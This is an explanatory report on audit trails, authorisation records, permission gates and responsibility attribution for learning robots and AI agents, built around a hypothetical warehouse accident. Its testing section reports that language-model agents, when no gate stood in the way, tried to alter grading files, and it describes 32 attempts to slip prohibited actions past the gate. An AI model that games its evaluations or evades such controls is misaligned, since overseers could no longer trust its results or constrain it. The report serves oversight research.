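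Some of the surrounding paperwork also serves as a kind of authorisation record. The British Vehicle Certification Agency's *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles* asks manufacturers to explain how to download the stored data and how long the car keeps it. A manufacturer that uses a software update to add automated lane keeping to a car already on the road must also explain how it will ensure the owner's or keeper's consent.

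### Cars without a driver

On 24 June 2026, the UN adopted its first global rules for fully autonomous vehicles, due to take effect in January 2027. The Straits Times' *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars, says UN* (2026) reports that manufacturers will have to test their systems rigorously, have their safety management audited, monitor their vehicles and record data. The rules include a global technical regulation that China, the European Union, Britain, the United States, Canada and Japan drew up together, according to Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026).

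The transport consultancy TRL describes a broader storage system for such vehicles, which also logs when the automated system brakes, signals or uses its lights. TRL's *Regulatory preparation for ADS approval* presents the challenge as defining a set of data that people can use to understand collisions, near misses and emergency manoeuvres. Such data could show whether a car followed the correct procedure, even if nobody could explain why its network started that procedure.

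When a car has no driver, knowing that it was driving itself doesn't identify anyone who can answer questions. The people closest to its decisions may be remote assistants. Waymo, which runs driverless taxis, said in 2024 that its remote staff respond to requests from the cars and can propose a path, but that the car's software keeps control of the driving. Cruise, a former competitor, said in 2023 that its cars received remote assistance 2–4% of the time on average.

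Such statements describe how a fleet works in general. After an accident, an investigator needs a record of the particular exchange: the car's request, what the assistant could see, the assistant's answer and how long it took, and whether the car followed it. Regulation No. 157 has no entry for a message from someone outside the car, because it was written for cars with a driver in the seat.

The difference between advice and permission also matters here. An assistant who proposes a path that the car can reject has given advice, while one who raises the car's speed limit has authorised and enabled whatever speed the car then chooses within the new limit.

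### How complete such records are

Nian, Yuan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditable Agents*, propose ways to measure the completeness of a software agent's records. Three of them carry over directly to a robot:

coverage = relevant actions in the record / all relevant actions

fidelity = average share of the required fields present in each recorded action

attribution = relevant actions with a full chain of responsibility / all relevant actions

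Suppose four actions matter in the warehouse: the supplier's release of the update, its installation, and the two permissions to go fast. The record omits the release. The entry for the installation has five of the six items listed earlier, and the entry for each permission has three. Only the installation can be traced to the person who ordered it. Coverage is 3/4, or 75%. Fidelity is (5/6 + 3/6 + 3/6) / 3, or about 61%, and attribution is 1/4, or 25%. If the supplier published only the coverage figure, the record would look better than it is.

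A single missing field can make it impossible to check whether a rule was followed, however many other events the record contains. For example, a site rule might allow only a manager on shift to lift slow mode. If the record omits who lifted it, nobody can tell from the record whether the site followed the rule. Nian and colleagues prove this for rules that a computer can check. They also measure how many phases of a task the record covers, since approvals, refusals and repeated attempts often go missing. A missing refusal can affect how people judge an assistant's permission, for example if the system had refused the same request a minute earlier.

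Someone may also alter a record after an accident. Nian and colleagues rank protection from level 0, where anyone can change an entry unnoticed, to level 3. At level 1, nobody can delete or reorder entries. Level 2 adds a chain of codes:

hᵢ = H(eᵢ, hᵢ₋₁)

Here eᵢ is entry i, and H is a function that turns it and the previous code into a new short code, hᵢ. Changing an old entry changes its code and breaks the link to every later code. Level 3 adds digital signatures, so that outsiders can check the record without relying on the system that produced it. None of these levels shows that an entry was true when written, and signing an old record does not show whether it was changed before the signature.

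Keeping a well-protected record need not slow a system much. Nian and colleagues describe a program that intercepts a software agent's actions, then allows them, blocks them or refers them to a person. It produced signed and chained records with a median delay of 8.3 milliseconds. A robot moving at 2 metres per second would travel less than 2 centimetres in that time. But the program recorded only the immediate actor and the session, not the full chain of people and programs behind the action. Nian and colleagues also relied on tools they built themselves, and they have not yet fully audited a working system.

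An industry survey suggests that full chains are uncommon. The Cloud Security Alliance (2026), an industry association, found that only 28% of organisations could reliably trace their software agents' actions to "a human or system" across all environments. Surapani and colleagues cite this as the share that can trace actions to "a human sponsor", but that is a stricter test, and fewer organisations may meet it. The survey, which did not cover robots, drew 285 responses from IT and security professionals in September and October 2025. Strata Identity, which sells software for managing agents' identities, paid for the survey and helped to write the questions.

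The closest evidence on robots is *From AI-Enabled Remote Patient Monitoring Toward Agentic Robotics* (Ragusa, Guiducci and Cavallo, 2027), a review of papers on 93 systems for monitoring or assisting patients, 16 of which were robots. For 24 of the systems (25.8%), the reviewers found either no governance mechanism, such as human oversight or a way to override the system, or too little information to tell. They call this a gap in readiness and reporting, not proof that the safeguards were missing. The papers on the other systems may not describe a full authorisation record either, because one such mechanism was enough to count.

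Ragusa and colleagues also sorted the systems by who authorises an action. The gap affected one of the 14 systems that prepare or trigger actions under a person's authorisation or supervision, and two of the eight that act within fixed rules without immediate confirmation. These numbers are too small for a firm comparison, but the distinction matters for what can be recorded. A person's approval of each action can be recorded, but when a robot acts within standing rules, the record can only identify who set the rules and who was supervising. The warehouse robot's braking falls into the second group, since nobody approves each decision to brake.

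### The record for the warehouse accident

A full authorisation record for the invented accident might show that the updated policy is version 7 and that the remote assistant works for the supplier.

| Stage | Who, and in what role | What they did | Limits and expiry | What they knew | Policy version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Design approval | Supplier's chief engineer | Let the learned policy decide when to brake | All robots of this model, no expiry | Results of early trials | 1 |
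| Release | Supplier's safety manager | Approved the update | Sites shared with people, at both speeds | The update had passed the supplier's braking tests | 7 |
| Site deployment | Supplier's technician | Installed the update | This site, until the next update | The safety manager had approved it | 7 |
| Aisle permission | Site manager | Lifted slow mode to clear a backlog | Aisle 4, no expiry | The robot had had no accidents there | 6 |
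| Trip permission | Remote assistant | Lifted slow mode to make up a delay | One trip | The robot's request and camera view | 7 |
| Live supervision | Remote assistant | Did not stop the robot | Until the end of the trip | No alert arrived before the impact | 7 |

In practice each row would also have a name and a time, so an investigator would know whom to question and about what. The site manager and the assistant each authorised high speed, and the record contains no sign that either knew of the other's permission. The technician enabled the new version to run but did not judge it safe. The assistant did not intervene but had no alert to respond to, so the investigator would also question the supplier about its decision on when the robot should raise one.

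The table shows a problem that the robot's log would not have shown. The site manager lifted slow mode while the robot was running version 6, based on that version's record in the aisle, and the permission was still in force when version 7 hit the worker. The table does not explain why version 7 failed to brake, and adding another row about people would not explain it either.

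## Keeping authorisation valid while the robot learns

The site manager's permission in the warehouse stopped being valid when version 7 replaced version 6. Robots that learn on the job can also change in other ways that invalidate their approvals, sometimes without a change in version number.

### How approvals go stale

Training a policy on new tasks can make it worse at tasks it has already learned. *Can Vision-Language-Action Models Learn from Real-World Data Continually without Forgetting?* (Zhu, Hong and colleagues, 2026) trained π0.5 on five tasks in turn and tested it on a physical robot arm. Scores from 0 to 100 measured how much of each task the arm completed. Separate policies, each trained on one task, averaged 86.9. The policy trained on all five in turn averaged 31.4, with 20 on the first task and 0 on the second. Mixing stored demonstrations of earlier tasks into the later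 training raised the average to 97.2.

*Pretrained Vision-Language-Action Models are Surprisingly Resistant to Forgetting in Continual Learning* (2026) reports a similar pattern in simulation. Two large pretrained models forgot almost nothing on average when the researchers kept a fifth of the old data in the training mix. Without any old data, their success on earlier tasks fell by about 70 and 75 percentage points on one set of ten tasks. Both studies measured only how well the robots completed tasks. If a supplier stores only recordings of successful deliveries, the robot might keep its ability to deliver but lose some of its ability to brake.

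Retesting every behaviour after every update is impractical, according to the survey *Vision-Language-Action Safety* (2026), because there are too many possible inputs and the outputs vary. Safe behaviour can therefore degrade unnoticed until something goes wrong. Developers can instead limit how much an update may change the policy. In *Learning from Runtime Feedback through Failure-Bank Self-Evolution for Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026), a policy retrains on its own recorded failures. The system accepts the update only if the error on held-out data and the change in the policy's first action stay within fixed limits. This filter is useful, but in Ko's example of the robot that does not stop, the next action predicted the rest of the episode poorly.

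A robot's behaviour can also change while its weights stay the same, so an inspector who only compared weights would miss the change. *VLRLA* (2026) describes a policy that adapts by drawing on a memory of its earlier attempts and their rewards.

Other systems acquire whole new skills. *Governable Individuals* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) describes ASPIRE, an NVIDIA system that writes robot skills as program code and keeps those that pass its tests. Its success on unfamiliar long tasks rose from 4% to 31% with no person involved. Whoever approved the original robot had not considered these skills. Small add-ons to a model raise a similar problem. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) warns that an add-on may gain wider authority once someone loads it into a working system, and that merging several can invalidate the assumptions under which developers tested each one.

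Some changes come from outside the robot. If the policy runs on a supplier's computers, the supplier can replace it and keep the old name. Qin and colleagues know of no documented robot incident with this cause, but they point out that the name is no longer evidence of which policy is running. An operator may also move a policy to a different robot body. A speed limit that was safe for a light robot may be too high for a heavy one, which needs more room to stop.

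### Approving the limits instead of the network

Requiring new approval after every change would make learning on the job pointless. Qin and colleagues propose that the operator approve a fixed set of limits and let everything inside them change. They call a robot under this scheme a "governable individual". The scheme works in five steps.

1. The operator writes a statement S of what the robot is for, what it must never do, how much authority it has, which kinds of skill and memory it may have, which bodies it may use, who may update it and how its actions are audited.
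2. As in a chained log, a hash function h turns the statement into a short code, H = h(S). H serves as the robot's identity, and the software recalculates it at every start. The weights are not part of S, so they can change without affecting H.
3. Every action the policy proposes goes through a gate, a separate program that works out the action's effects and blocks it if any of them is outside the limits.
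4. The robot learns freely within the limits, and the system logs what changes.
5. Only the operator can widen the limits, by signing a new statement with a secret digital key. This produces a new H, which goes on a public record. Narrowing the limits needs no signature, but a change that grants anything new needs one, whatever else it takes away. A new body or a new supplier's model also needs a signature.

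In the version that the researchers tested, the gate's rule amounts to

allow action a in situation σ only if E(a, σ) ⊆ L

where E(a, σ) is the set of effects that the action might have and L is the set of permitted effects. The gate ignores what the policy calls the action. It also has to count combinations as effects in their own right. An operator might permit high speed and heavy loads but not a heavy load at high speed, and a gate that checked the two separately would miss this.

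A robot can learn a rule from experience that exceeds its limits but doesn't look like a request for more authority. Qin and colleagues compare two lessons from handling a glass shelf. "Grip lower" is harmless, but a general rule to override the grip limits when uncertain would give the robot authority that nobody had granted. The gate must therefore still block the actions that follow from that rule.

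Their companion technical report, *Governed Individuation* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026), proves a bound on how often the scheme can fail. Over n checks,

P(some action exceeds the limits) ≤ δ_A(n) + δ_impl + δ_hash

The first term is the probability that the gate misjudges an effect at least once. The second covers software faults that let an action bypass the gate, and the third covers a forged statement or signature. No term depends on what the policy has learned, because the policy can only propose actions. The proof assumes that nothing the robot learns can alter the statement, the keys or the gate.

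This scheme would not have caught the stale permission in the warehouse. High speed in aisle 4 was within the limits under both versions, and Qin and colleagues treat an ordinary update as a change inside the limits, so H would have stayed the same. The scheme controls what a robot may do, but the manager's permission was based on how well the robot did it. An operator could partly address this by adding a condition to the statement. If, for example, only versions that had passed a particular braking test at the site were allowed to travel fast, version 7 would have started in slow mode.

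The gate might not have stopped the robot either. To block "keep driving", it would have had to detect the worker and predict that the robot was about to hit them. A gate that relied on the policy's perception could repeat the policy's mistake. A separate scanner would give the gate independent evidence.

### How the researchers tested it

The tests used software agents, not robots. In the companion report, Qin and colleagues asked language models to repair faulty programs. The gate prohibited changing the files used to grade the work, reading secrets, changing the agent's own rules and altering the audit log. Without the gate, two small models each tried to change the grading files in all 12 runs of their hardest task. With the gate, no such change took effect.

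The researchers then tried to get prohibited actions past the gate in 32 ways, eight for each kind of effect. A gate that judged actions by their names or stated purposes allowed 75% of these attempts. Searching the actions for prohibited text reduced this to 50%, and working out in advance which files they would affect reduced it to 25%. A gate that also tracked what each action affected as it ran allowed none.

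Deeper checks clearly helped, but the zero is less impressive than it looks because the 32 cases included a type that had already defeated the weaker gates before the researchers built the strongest one. New cases might still get through. Files are also much easier to track than people. A computer can observe which file a program changes, while the effect of a motor command depends on where people are standing and how well the wheels grip the floor. Qin and colleagues say they did not test physical execution.

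Qin and colleagues also state that the guarantee holds only if the gate's effect check is sound, meaning it never misses an effect. No method can work out the effects of every possible program, so they recommend restricting a robot to defined types of action whose effects can be tracked by software. A policy that sends a continuous stream of motor commands does not fit easily into such types.

Two simpler approaches did poorly in tests. One was to teach the model its limits. Three small models each wrote a general rule based on actions the gate had refused, then followed it on new tasks. They proposed fewer prohibited actions than before, and one model's rate fell from 34% to zero. But rules based on scrambled reasons worked just as well for one model and better for the other two, which suggests that the models had become more cautious in general rather than learned the operator's rule. Each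 model had only seven new tasks, too few for the improvement to be statistically significant.

The other approach was to question a model regularly and raise an alarm if its answers changed. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, which come from different companies, gave identical answers to all 24 questions in the test. Both got full marks, so harder questions might distinguish them, but a fixed test can reveal only differences in what it covers. For the same reason, version 7 could have passed every braking test that version 6 passed and still behaved differently in aisle 4.

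The identical answers also expose a weakness in the proposal, which requires a signature for a new supplier's model. If a supplier switches models without telling anyone, H stays the same and a behavioural test may detect nothing. Qin and colleagues say that detecting such switches is an open problem when suppliers can learn the test. Until someone solves it, the rule depends largely on suppliers' honesty.

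The researchers disclose that they built AEROS, the research system that provides their examples of the scheme in operation, and they ask readers to weigh those examples accordingly. AEROS does not include the strongest gate. The researchers know of no demonstration that follows one robot through its whole service life under the scheme and compares it with an equally capable robot outside the scheme. They also worry that operators who have to sign too often will stop paying attention.

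### Watching the robot while it acts

An approval can also become unsuitable within seconds, for instance when someone walks into an aisle that was empty when the robot set off. *Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) presents a software layer that keeps checking an action after it has begun. The robot's planner cannot move the robot directly. It has to request a skill, such as grasping, from a library that lists each skill's preconditions, required permissions and risks.

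The layer first checks whether the robot may use the skill in its current setting. It then compares the details of the request, such as force, speed and location, with the rules, and can allow the request, modify it, refuse it or refer it to a person. During the action, a monitor checks for violations. If it finds one, the layer can pause the robot, return it to a safe state or hand control to a person. The rules depend on the setting, so a grasp that is allowed at full speed in an empty test area may have to be slower near people.

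The researchers ran 1,000 simulated trials for each combination of method and task. The layer blocked 96.2% of unauthorised actions, and two systems that check only before an action did equally well. The layer also detected 61.3% of the violations that arose during an action, while the other two systems detected none. The share of cases in which the robot carried on unsafely fell from 100% to 22.2%.

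The 61.3% results largely from the probabilities the researchers chose for the simulation. They gave the monitor a fixed chance of detecting a violation in each of four settings, ranging from 30% to 90% and averaging 60%. The monitor detected only 24.8% of cases in which a person came too close, because it checked for people only in the setting labelled as shared with humans. If a warehouse wrongly labelled an aisle as free of people, a monitor designed like this would fail to detect anyone who walked into it.

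Qin and colleagues acknowledge that a learned policy that turns images directly into movements may have no separate skills to approve, and that developers might have to restructure it first. Alternatively, the layer could limit the robot's speed or the area it may enter. Slow mode is one such limit, and software can enforce it even if nobody can explain how the network works.

### Testing whether controls survive an upgrade

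*EmbodiedGovBench*, a benchmark by Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026), scores whether people can keep robots under control separately from whether the robots complete their tasks. It covers seven areas: unauthorised actions, changing conditions, recovery from failure, moving rules to a new setting, upgrades, human intervention and the completeness of the audit trail.

The published experiment used 125 simulated household scenarios and four planners. The task-only planner chose the action that seemed most likely to complete the task. The second, modelled on Google's SayCan, gave priority to actions it rated as feasible, and the third wrote code to combine its skills. The fourth, called "controlled", was the task-only planner with added permission checks, version checks and a log.

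| Result | Task only | SayCan-style | Code-writing | Controlled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overall control score (0 to 1) | 0.58 | 0.72 | 0.64 | 0.94 |
| Tasks completed | 89.6% | 89.6% | 88.0% | 69.6% |
| Upgrades detected | 40% | 68% | 40% | 100% |
| Rate of permission violations after an upgrade | 50% | 28% | 47% | 0% |
| Human interventions detected | 0% | 0% | 56% | 100% |
| Audit completeness in tests of unauthorised actions | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% |

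Three planners completed nearly the same number of tasks but differed widely in how well they respected permissions. Measuring task success alone would not have shown this. The controlled planner completed fewer tasks, but some of that loss is desirable, because in the intervention scenarios a planner could ignore a person's order to stop and still get credit for finishing the task.

The controlled planner scored highest partly because of how the test was designed. Qin and colleagues added a log and a version checker to this planner, then scored all four planners on logging and version checking. They also wrote the rules that determined the correct answers. The SayCan-style and code-writing planners only approximate the original systems. Qin and colleagues say nobody has yet shown that a high score predicts fewer problems in real use.

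The upgrade tests show how much a version check can achieve. The controlled planner detected every upgrade and never exceeded the new permissions, but it scored only 0.32 out of 1 for adapting its plans. The upgrades changed a skill's version number or permissions, or withdrew the skill. The tests did not cover the different problem of a new version with the same permissions but worse braking.

### Tracing a version to its training data

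Investigators who suspect an upgrade is at fault need to know what went into it. *RoboLineage* (2026) presents open-source software that links each version of a policy to the evidence behind it. AI agents review recordings of the robot's attempts and decide which are suitable for training, and people resolve the uncertain cases. The software freezes the selected data before training starts. It then links the new policy to that data, its parent version and the code that trained it, and later adds the test results and the decision to release, hold or withdraw the policy.

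The developers tested this on three types of real robot. The agents' decisions about what to do with each of 500 recordings matched those of experts in 96.4% of cases. The agents accepted about four (2.1%) of the 194 recordings that the experts had rejected. Policies trained on data selected this way succeeded in 92.7% of trials, compared with 93.1% when experts managed the process. People's working time for a cycle of 30 recordings fell from about 130 minutes to 54, not counting the initial set-up. The links took up less than 0.1% as much storage as the raw recordings.

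Keeping such a history therefore need not worsen the policy or slow the work. But most of the tasks were on tabletops, and the developers have not tested the software on navigation or on fleets spread over many sites. They also have not tested whether an investigator can trace a fault through the records. As with TRACE, a complete entry can contain a wrong reason.

In the warehouse case, the history might show that the supplier had left out recordings in which the robot stopped for a person, because those deliveries had failed. This would be a good lead, since version 7 would have had fewer examples of braking to learn from. To confirm it, engineers would have to restore the recordings, retrain the policy and test whether it braked more reliably.

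### What the records establish after an accident

With a signed statement of limits and a history of each version, investigators could establish which limits applied when the robot hit the worker, who had widened them, whether the gate had allowed the robot's speed, and which data version 7 was trained on. If the robot's H matched no signed statement, they would know that someone had changed the limits outside the agreed procedure.

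Qin and colleagues suggest that regulators and insurers could use H to check an agent without having to trust whoever trained it. If H was unchanged, they would know only that the robot's limits were the same. The robot might still have new weights and memories, and brake differently. Calling H the robot's "identity" makes it easy to confuse its limits with how it drives. The limits may also have been too generous from the start.

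If the supplier has kept version 6, investigators can use the records to test whether the impact would have happened without the update. They can run versions 6 and 7 many times on the images recorded before the impact and compare how often each one brakes. This is not a full replay, because version 6 might have approached the worker differently. But if version 6 reliably brakes on these images and version 7 does not, the supplier has good reason to withdraw the update from its other robots, even if nobody can yet explain what went wrong inside the network.

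## Calculating responsibility from records

A good record of the warehouse accident shows that the supplier released the update and that the site manager and the remote assistant each lifted slow mode, but not how much each of these acts mattered. Researchers have proposed ways to calculate this from how much the accident depended on each party. The result is only useful if the parties accept the record as genuine, and each may have a reason to dispute it.

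### Detecting changes to a record

A digital signature shows whose key signed an entry, and a chain of codes reveals later changes. But checking one entry in a chain can mean recomputing a long stretch of it. A Merkle tree makes the check much shorter. For a record with four entries, e₁ to e₄, a hash function H produces

h₁ = H(e₁), h₂ = H(e₂), h₃ = H(e₃), h₄ = H(e₄)

h₁₂ = H(h₁, h₂) and h₃₄ = H(h₃, h₄)

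root = H(h₁₂, h₃₄)

Changing any entry changes the root. To prove that e₃ is in the record, the site hands over e₃, h₄ and h₁₂. Anyone who already holds the root can recompute it from these and compare the two, without seeing the other entries. Doubling the length of the record adds only one code to the proof. *Right to History* (2026) cites a design in which the proof for a log of 80 million events takes up 3 kilobytes.

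Someone other than the record's owner has to hold the root. If the site has the only copy of the root, it can change an entry, recompute all the codes and present a record that passes every check. The site can no longer do this unnoticed if the supplier, the insurer and a regulator receive each new root as the software produces it.

### Events that nobody recorded

These methods protect only what has been recorded. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) describes a recorder that uses hash chains and Merkle trees to log software agents' events. The paper explicitly excludes completeness from its goals, so the recorder guarantees only the entries it receives, which may not include every event.

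*Auditable Claims about AI Agents* (Zhao, 2026) gives the example of a firm whose AI agent sends emails. The agent's signed log lists three emails with attachments and passes every check, but a separate log kept by the firm's mail gateway lists four. The agent may have sent the fourth outside its logged path, the agent's log may have lost an entry, or a person may have used the same account. Nobody would have noticed the discrepancy without the gateway's log.

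Zhao proves that this problem is general. If an operator could have left out a violation without changing anybody else's records, then no signature or hash chain on the operator's own log can establish that there were no violations. Disproving a claim is easier, since one recorded case of slow mode being lifted without a manager's approval would refute the claim that managers approved every case, provided the log of approvals is complete.

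Independent records seem to be rare. *Hearsay* (2026) examined sixteen software frameworks for AI agents, and in all of them only the program running the agent wrote the agent's record. Zhao reports from the same research that a hash chain over such a record flagged none of the 28 omissions and fabrications the researchers had introduced, while a log kept outside the program flagged all of them.

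In the warehouse, the robot's speed controller could keep a log separate from the site's permission system. If the controller raised the speed limit and the permission system had no matching entry, an investigator would know something was missing. But if a director had phoned the site manager that morning and demanded faster deliveries, neither system would have a record of the call.

### How Audita works

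*Audita* (Du and Chen, 2026) contains the most complete proposal for calculating responsibility from such records. Its six-step system is designed for groups of robots, AI agents and people who send each other commands.

1. **Recording.** Every message contains its author, its content, the earlier messages it acts on, the effect its author intends and a signature. Recipients acknowledge each delivery. At regular intervals, the software seals the new messages in a Merkle tree and publishes the root. If somebody later deletes a message, the sealed codes, the receipts and the messages that cite it reveal the gap.
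2. **Defining the outcome.** The operator states the harm as a condition that became true at a particular time, for example that a robot came within half a metre of a person. The software then follows the citations backwards from that moment.
3. **Checking effects.** The software drops any message whose intended effect did not happen or did not contribute to the outcome. A command to speed up does not count if the robot's motor was locked.
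4. **Grading causes.** The software applies Halpern's definition of an actual cause to the remaining messages. Each cause gets its degree of responsibility, 1/k, where k is the smallest number of messages that the test has to remove or hold fixed. A party receives the highest degree that any of its messages gets. Failing to send a required message, such as an order to halt, can also be a cause.
5. **Replaying.** The software re-runs the incident without the supposed cause. It reports the cause only if the risk of the outcome falls by at least a margin set in advance.
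6. **Giving a verdict.** For each party, the verdict lists the duties that applied, any breach of them, the degree of responsibility and the harm. This structure comes from the law of negligence.

An author who cites a message admits to having acted on it, so an investigator doesn't have to infer the connection from two messages being close together in time.

A signed message takes up 393 bytes and the records of a complete simulated incident about 118 kilobytes, far less than the camera images that replaying a learned policy would need.

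### Assumptions and guarantees

The guarantees depend on three assumptions, one of which is that every component can run again exactly as before, with the same weights, random numbers and surroundings. If some components cannot, Audita runs many replays and reports a statistical estimate instead. Any accident on a real robot requires such an estimate, because nobody can exactly reproduce how the floor, the wheels and the worker behaved.

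Audita also assumes that the parties influence each other only through recorded messages. The director's phone call would violate this assumption, and so would a second robot that blocked the aisle and forced the first to swerve. Du and Chen measured the effect in simulation by moving 31% of the coordination out of the record. The calculation then missed 0.157 of responsibility on their scale, although it did not assign too much to anyone.

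The remaining assumption is that nobody steals a signing key. A shared login causes a similar problem even without a theft.

Under these assumptions, Du and Chen prove five theorems. In plain words:

1. Audita finds a party culpable only if that party's own recorded conduct, or its failure to act, breached a duty.
2. If other parties departed from a declared standard and thereby made a party that kept its duties more of a cause of the harm, a replay can identify those departures and grade the people behind them.
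3. Deleting evidence cannot produce a clean acquittal. The verdict becomes less certain, and it states what is missing and who wrote it.
4. Where honest mistakes are possible, no test based only on the record can both clear everyone who kept their duties and catch everyone whose wrong output caused harm.
5. A finding that somebody culpably shifted blame onto another party must also rest on that person's own recorded breach.

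The first theorem is weaker than it sounds. As Du and Chen acknowledge, it follows from how they defined the verdict, and it protects parties only relative to a list of duties that someone has written. If those duties are minimal, hardly anyone can be culpable.

The fourth theorem matters most for learned policies. A supplier can run every test its duties require and still release a policy that fails to brake and injures a worker. Audita would then report that the supplier's update caused the injury but that it breached no duty. If the other parties had also kept their duties, the worker would learn who was involved, but Audita would find nobody culpable.

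### Tests on AI agents and simulated robots

Du and Chen first tested Audita on teams of language models solving school maths problems. A planner divided the work, three solvers each produced an answer, an aggregator combined the answers by a fixed rule, and a verifier checked the result. The researchers injected faults and generated three sets of 480 cases.

They then built CulpaBench, a benchmark of more than 1,000 simulated incidents in a facility with several robots. The incidents include two commands that would each have been enough to cause the harm, a command that never took effect, a failure to order a halt, and an error passed along a chain. They based the types of accident on 42 public records, mostly from US workplace safety agencies.

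The table shows each method's error, the total difference between the degrees it reported and the correct ones. The CulpaBench column shows the average error over five types of incident, with 300 simulated cases of each.

| Method | Error on maths problems | Error on CulpaBench |
|---|---|---|
| A language model reads the log and names a culprit | 0.589 | 0.303 |
| Remove one message at a time | 0.408 | 0.433 |
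| Shapley values | 0.223 | 0.452 |
| Audita without its list of duties | 0.408 | 0.367 |
| Audita | 0.170 | 0.000 |
| Audita without access to the correct maths answers | 0.159 | not tested separately |

Much of Audita's advantage comes from the list of duties. Without it, Audita did no better on the maths problems than the method of removing one message at a time. The correct degrees of responsibility were zero for anyone who had kept their duties, so methods that lacked the list were at a disadvantage. Even so, Shapley values had a lower error than Audita (0.041 against 0.111) when the team used the smallest language model.

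The maths results give a good reason not to look for a single culprit. In 138 of the 145 failures that Du and Chen analysed, a solver made the error and the aggregator shared responsibility, because fulfilling one of its duties would have prevented the failure. They put the proportion at 95–98%, although in one of the three sets it was 91% (43 of 47).

In 300 simulated accidents that no party had caused, Audita named no one, but the language models named a culprit every time, even though their instructions included "NONE" as a possible answer.

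The perfect score on CulpaBench is less informative because Du and Chen calculated the correct degrees with separate software that used the same definition of responsibility as Audita. An error of zero shows that Audita applies the definition correctly, not that the definition is a good way to judge an accident. The simulated robots carried out simple commands such as "halt" and "set speed", so the test did not cover a learned policy that fails for unknown reasons. In further tests, Audita never found a party culpable if that party had kept its duties, despite attempts to manipulate the record or the course of an incident.

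Audita's advantage also disappeared when it could not replay the incident. On 184 recorded failures of AI teams from another benchmark, a reduced version of Audita identified the right agent 40.8% of the time, compared with 41% to 51% for language models. Large incidents are also a problem because each additional candidate cause roughly doubles the calculation time. Fourteen candidates took 62 seconds, and at that rate thirty would take more than six weeks.

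### The warehouse accident

The warehouse accident has only three candidates if we consider just the update and the two liftings of slow mode. Suppose that version 6 would have braked in time and that a robot in slow mode would not have hurt the worker. The collision then needed the update and at least one of the liftings:

collision = update AND (manager's lifting OR assistant's lifting)

An investigator can test this by removing different acts.

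| Update | Manager's lifting | Assistant's lifting | Collision? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes, as happened |
| No | Yes | Yes | No |
| Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Yes | No | No | No |

Removing the update alone prevents the collision, so its degree of responsibility is 1. Removing either lifting alone does not prevent the collision, but removing both does. The smallest set that contains the manager's lifting therefore has two members, so that lifting's degree is 1/2, as is the assistant's. Neither the manager nor the assistant can now avoid responsibility by blaming the other, as both could under the but-for test.

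The three degrees add up to 2. The safety manager who approved the release and the technician who installed it would also each get a degree of 1, since the collision depended on both of them. Audita would mark the technician as a "conduit", meaning someone who faithfully passed on another person's decision.

None of the 42 accident records behind CulpaBench contained two causes that were each sufficient. Du and Chen included the pattern because lawyers and philosophers regard it as a hard case. Audita's result for this pattern can depend on a small detail of the robot's software. If the speed controller checked the manager's permission first and never read the assistant's, the assistant's permission had no effect on the trip. Audita would then give the manager 1 and the assistant 0, even though both had acted exactly as before.

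The calculation does not explain why version 7 failed to brake, and the degrees would be the same whatever the reason. But it does depend on the causal claim that version 6 would have braked. If version 6 would also have hit her, the update's degree is 0 and the two liftings keep their 1/2 each. Somebody has to run version 6 to find out, because even complete records of who approved what cannot show whether it would have braked.

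The answer may well be a probability. When exact replay is impossible, Audita reports a cause only if

observed drop in risk ≥ δ + 2√(ln(4/α) / 2n)

Here δ is the smallest drop that counts, α is the accepted chance of wrongly reporting a cause, and n is the number of replays run with the supposed cause and the number run without it. Suppose version 7 hits the worker in 90% of replays and version 6 in 60%, a drop of 30 percentage points. If δ is 10 points and α is 5%, the observed drop must be at least 40 points with 100 replays of each version, but only about 19 points with 1,000. The supplier's update would therefore count as a cause after 1,000 replays of each version but not after 100. If it did count, its degree of responsibility could be 1 even though version 6 would probably have hit the worker too.

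### Causal involvement and fault

A high degree of responsibility does not mean that somebody did anything wrong. Suppose the parties in the warehouse had the following duties.

| Party | Duty | Breach? | Degree |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supplier's safety manager | Release only versions that pass the braking tests | No | 1 |
| Site manager | Renew each speed permission after an update | Yes | 1/2 |
| Remote assistant | Check the camera view before lifting slow mode | No | 1/2 |

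Audita would find only the site manager culpable, although the safety manager has a higher degree. If the supplier also had a duty to compare each new version with the old one in a shared aisle, and had not done so, the safety manager would be culpable too, even though the causal facts were unchanged. When Du and Chen varied the duties in their simulations and kept the causal facts fixed, the finding of culpability changed in 69.8% of cases.

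Fault also depends on what people knew. Chockler and Halpern define a separate "degree of blame", which is the degree of responsibility a person could have expected before acting:

degree of blame = sum over possible situations of (probability of the situation × degree of responsibility in it)

In one example, a firing squad has ten marksmen, only one of whom has live bullets, and nobody knows which one. The marksman with live bullets has a degree of responsibility of 1 for the death and the others have 0, but each of the ten has a degree of blame of 1/10.

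Suppose the site manager thought the robot had a 98% chance of always braking in time, a 1% chance of failing when only the manager had lifted slow mode, and a 1% chance of failing when the assistant had lifted it as well. The manager's degree of blame is 0.01 × 1 + 0.01 × 1/2 = 0.015. If a careful manager would have realised that the permission might outlast the tested version and put each risk at 10%, the degree of blame is 0.15. Chockler and Halpern note that a court may care more about what somebody should have known than about what they knew.

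### Shares that add up to one

An insurer dividing a bill may want shares that add up to 100%. Hu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Agentic AI Requires Explicit Provenance*, propose such a scheme for AI agents. They start with each party's causal contribution:

κ = P(harm given what happened) − P(harm without that party's decisions)

A party's share is proportional to κ if the party should reasonably have foreseen the harm, and zero otherwise. Hu and colleagues judge foreseeability by what a reasonably informed person in the same role would have anticipated, so a firm cannot reduce its share by failing to investigate the risks. Any remaining responsibility goes to institutions, such as those that set standards, certify products or run compensation schemes, if they had the authority and capacity to close the gap and failed to do so.

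In the warehouse, the update's contribution is 1 − 0 = 1. But each lifting contributes 1 − 1 = 0, because the other would have been enough. The manager and the assistant both get zero, even though the robot went fast only because of them. Hu and colleagues say that real investigations can only approximate κ, but here the exact value is zero, so a better approximation would not help.

Their rules also do not determine the supplier's share. They make it "proportional to κ" without fixing the constant, and they assign the remainder to institutions. Giving the supplier 0.9 and institutions 0.1 would satisfy the rules, and so would the reverse. If the supplier could not have foreseen the failure, institutions would bear all of the responsibility. The scheme does not specify who bears the remainder if no institution had the power to prevent the harm.

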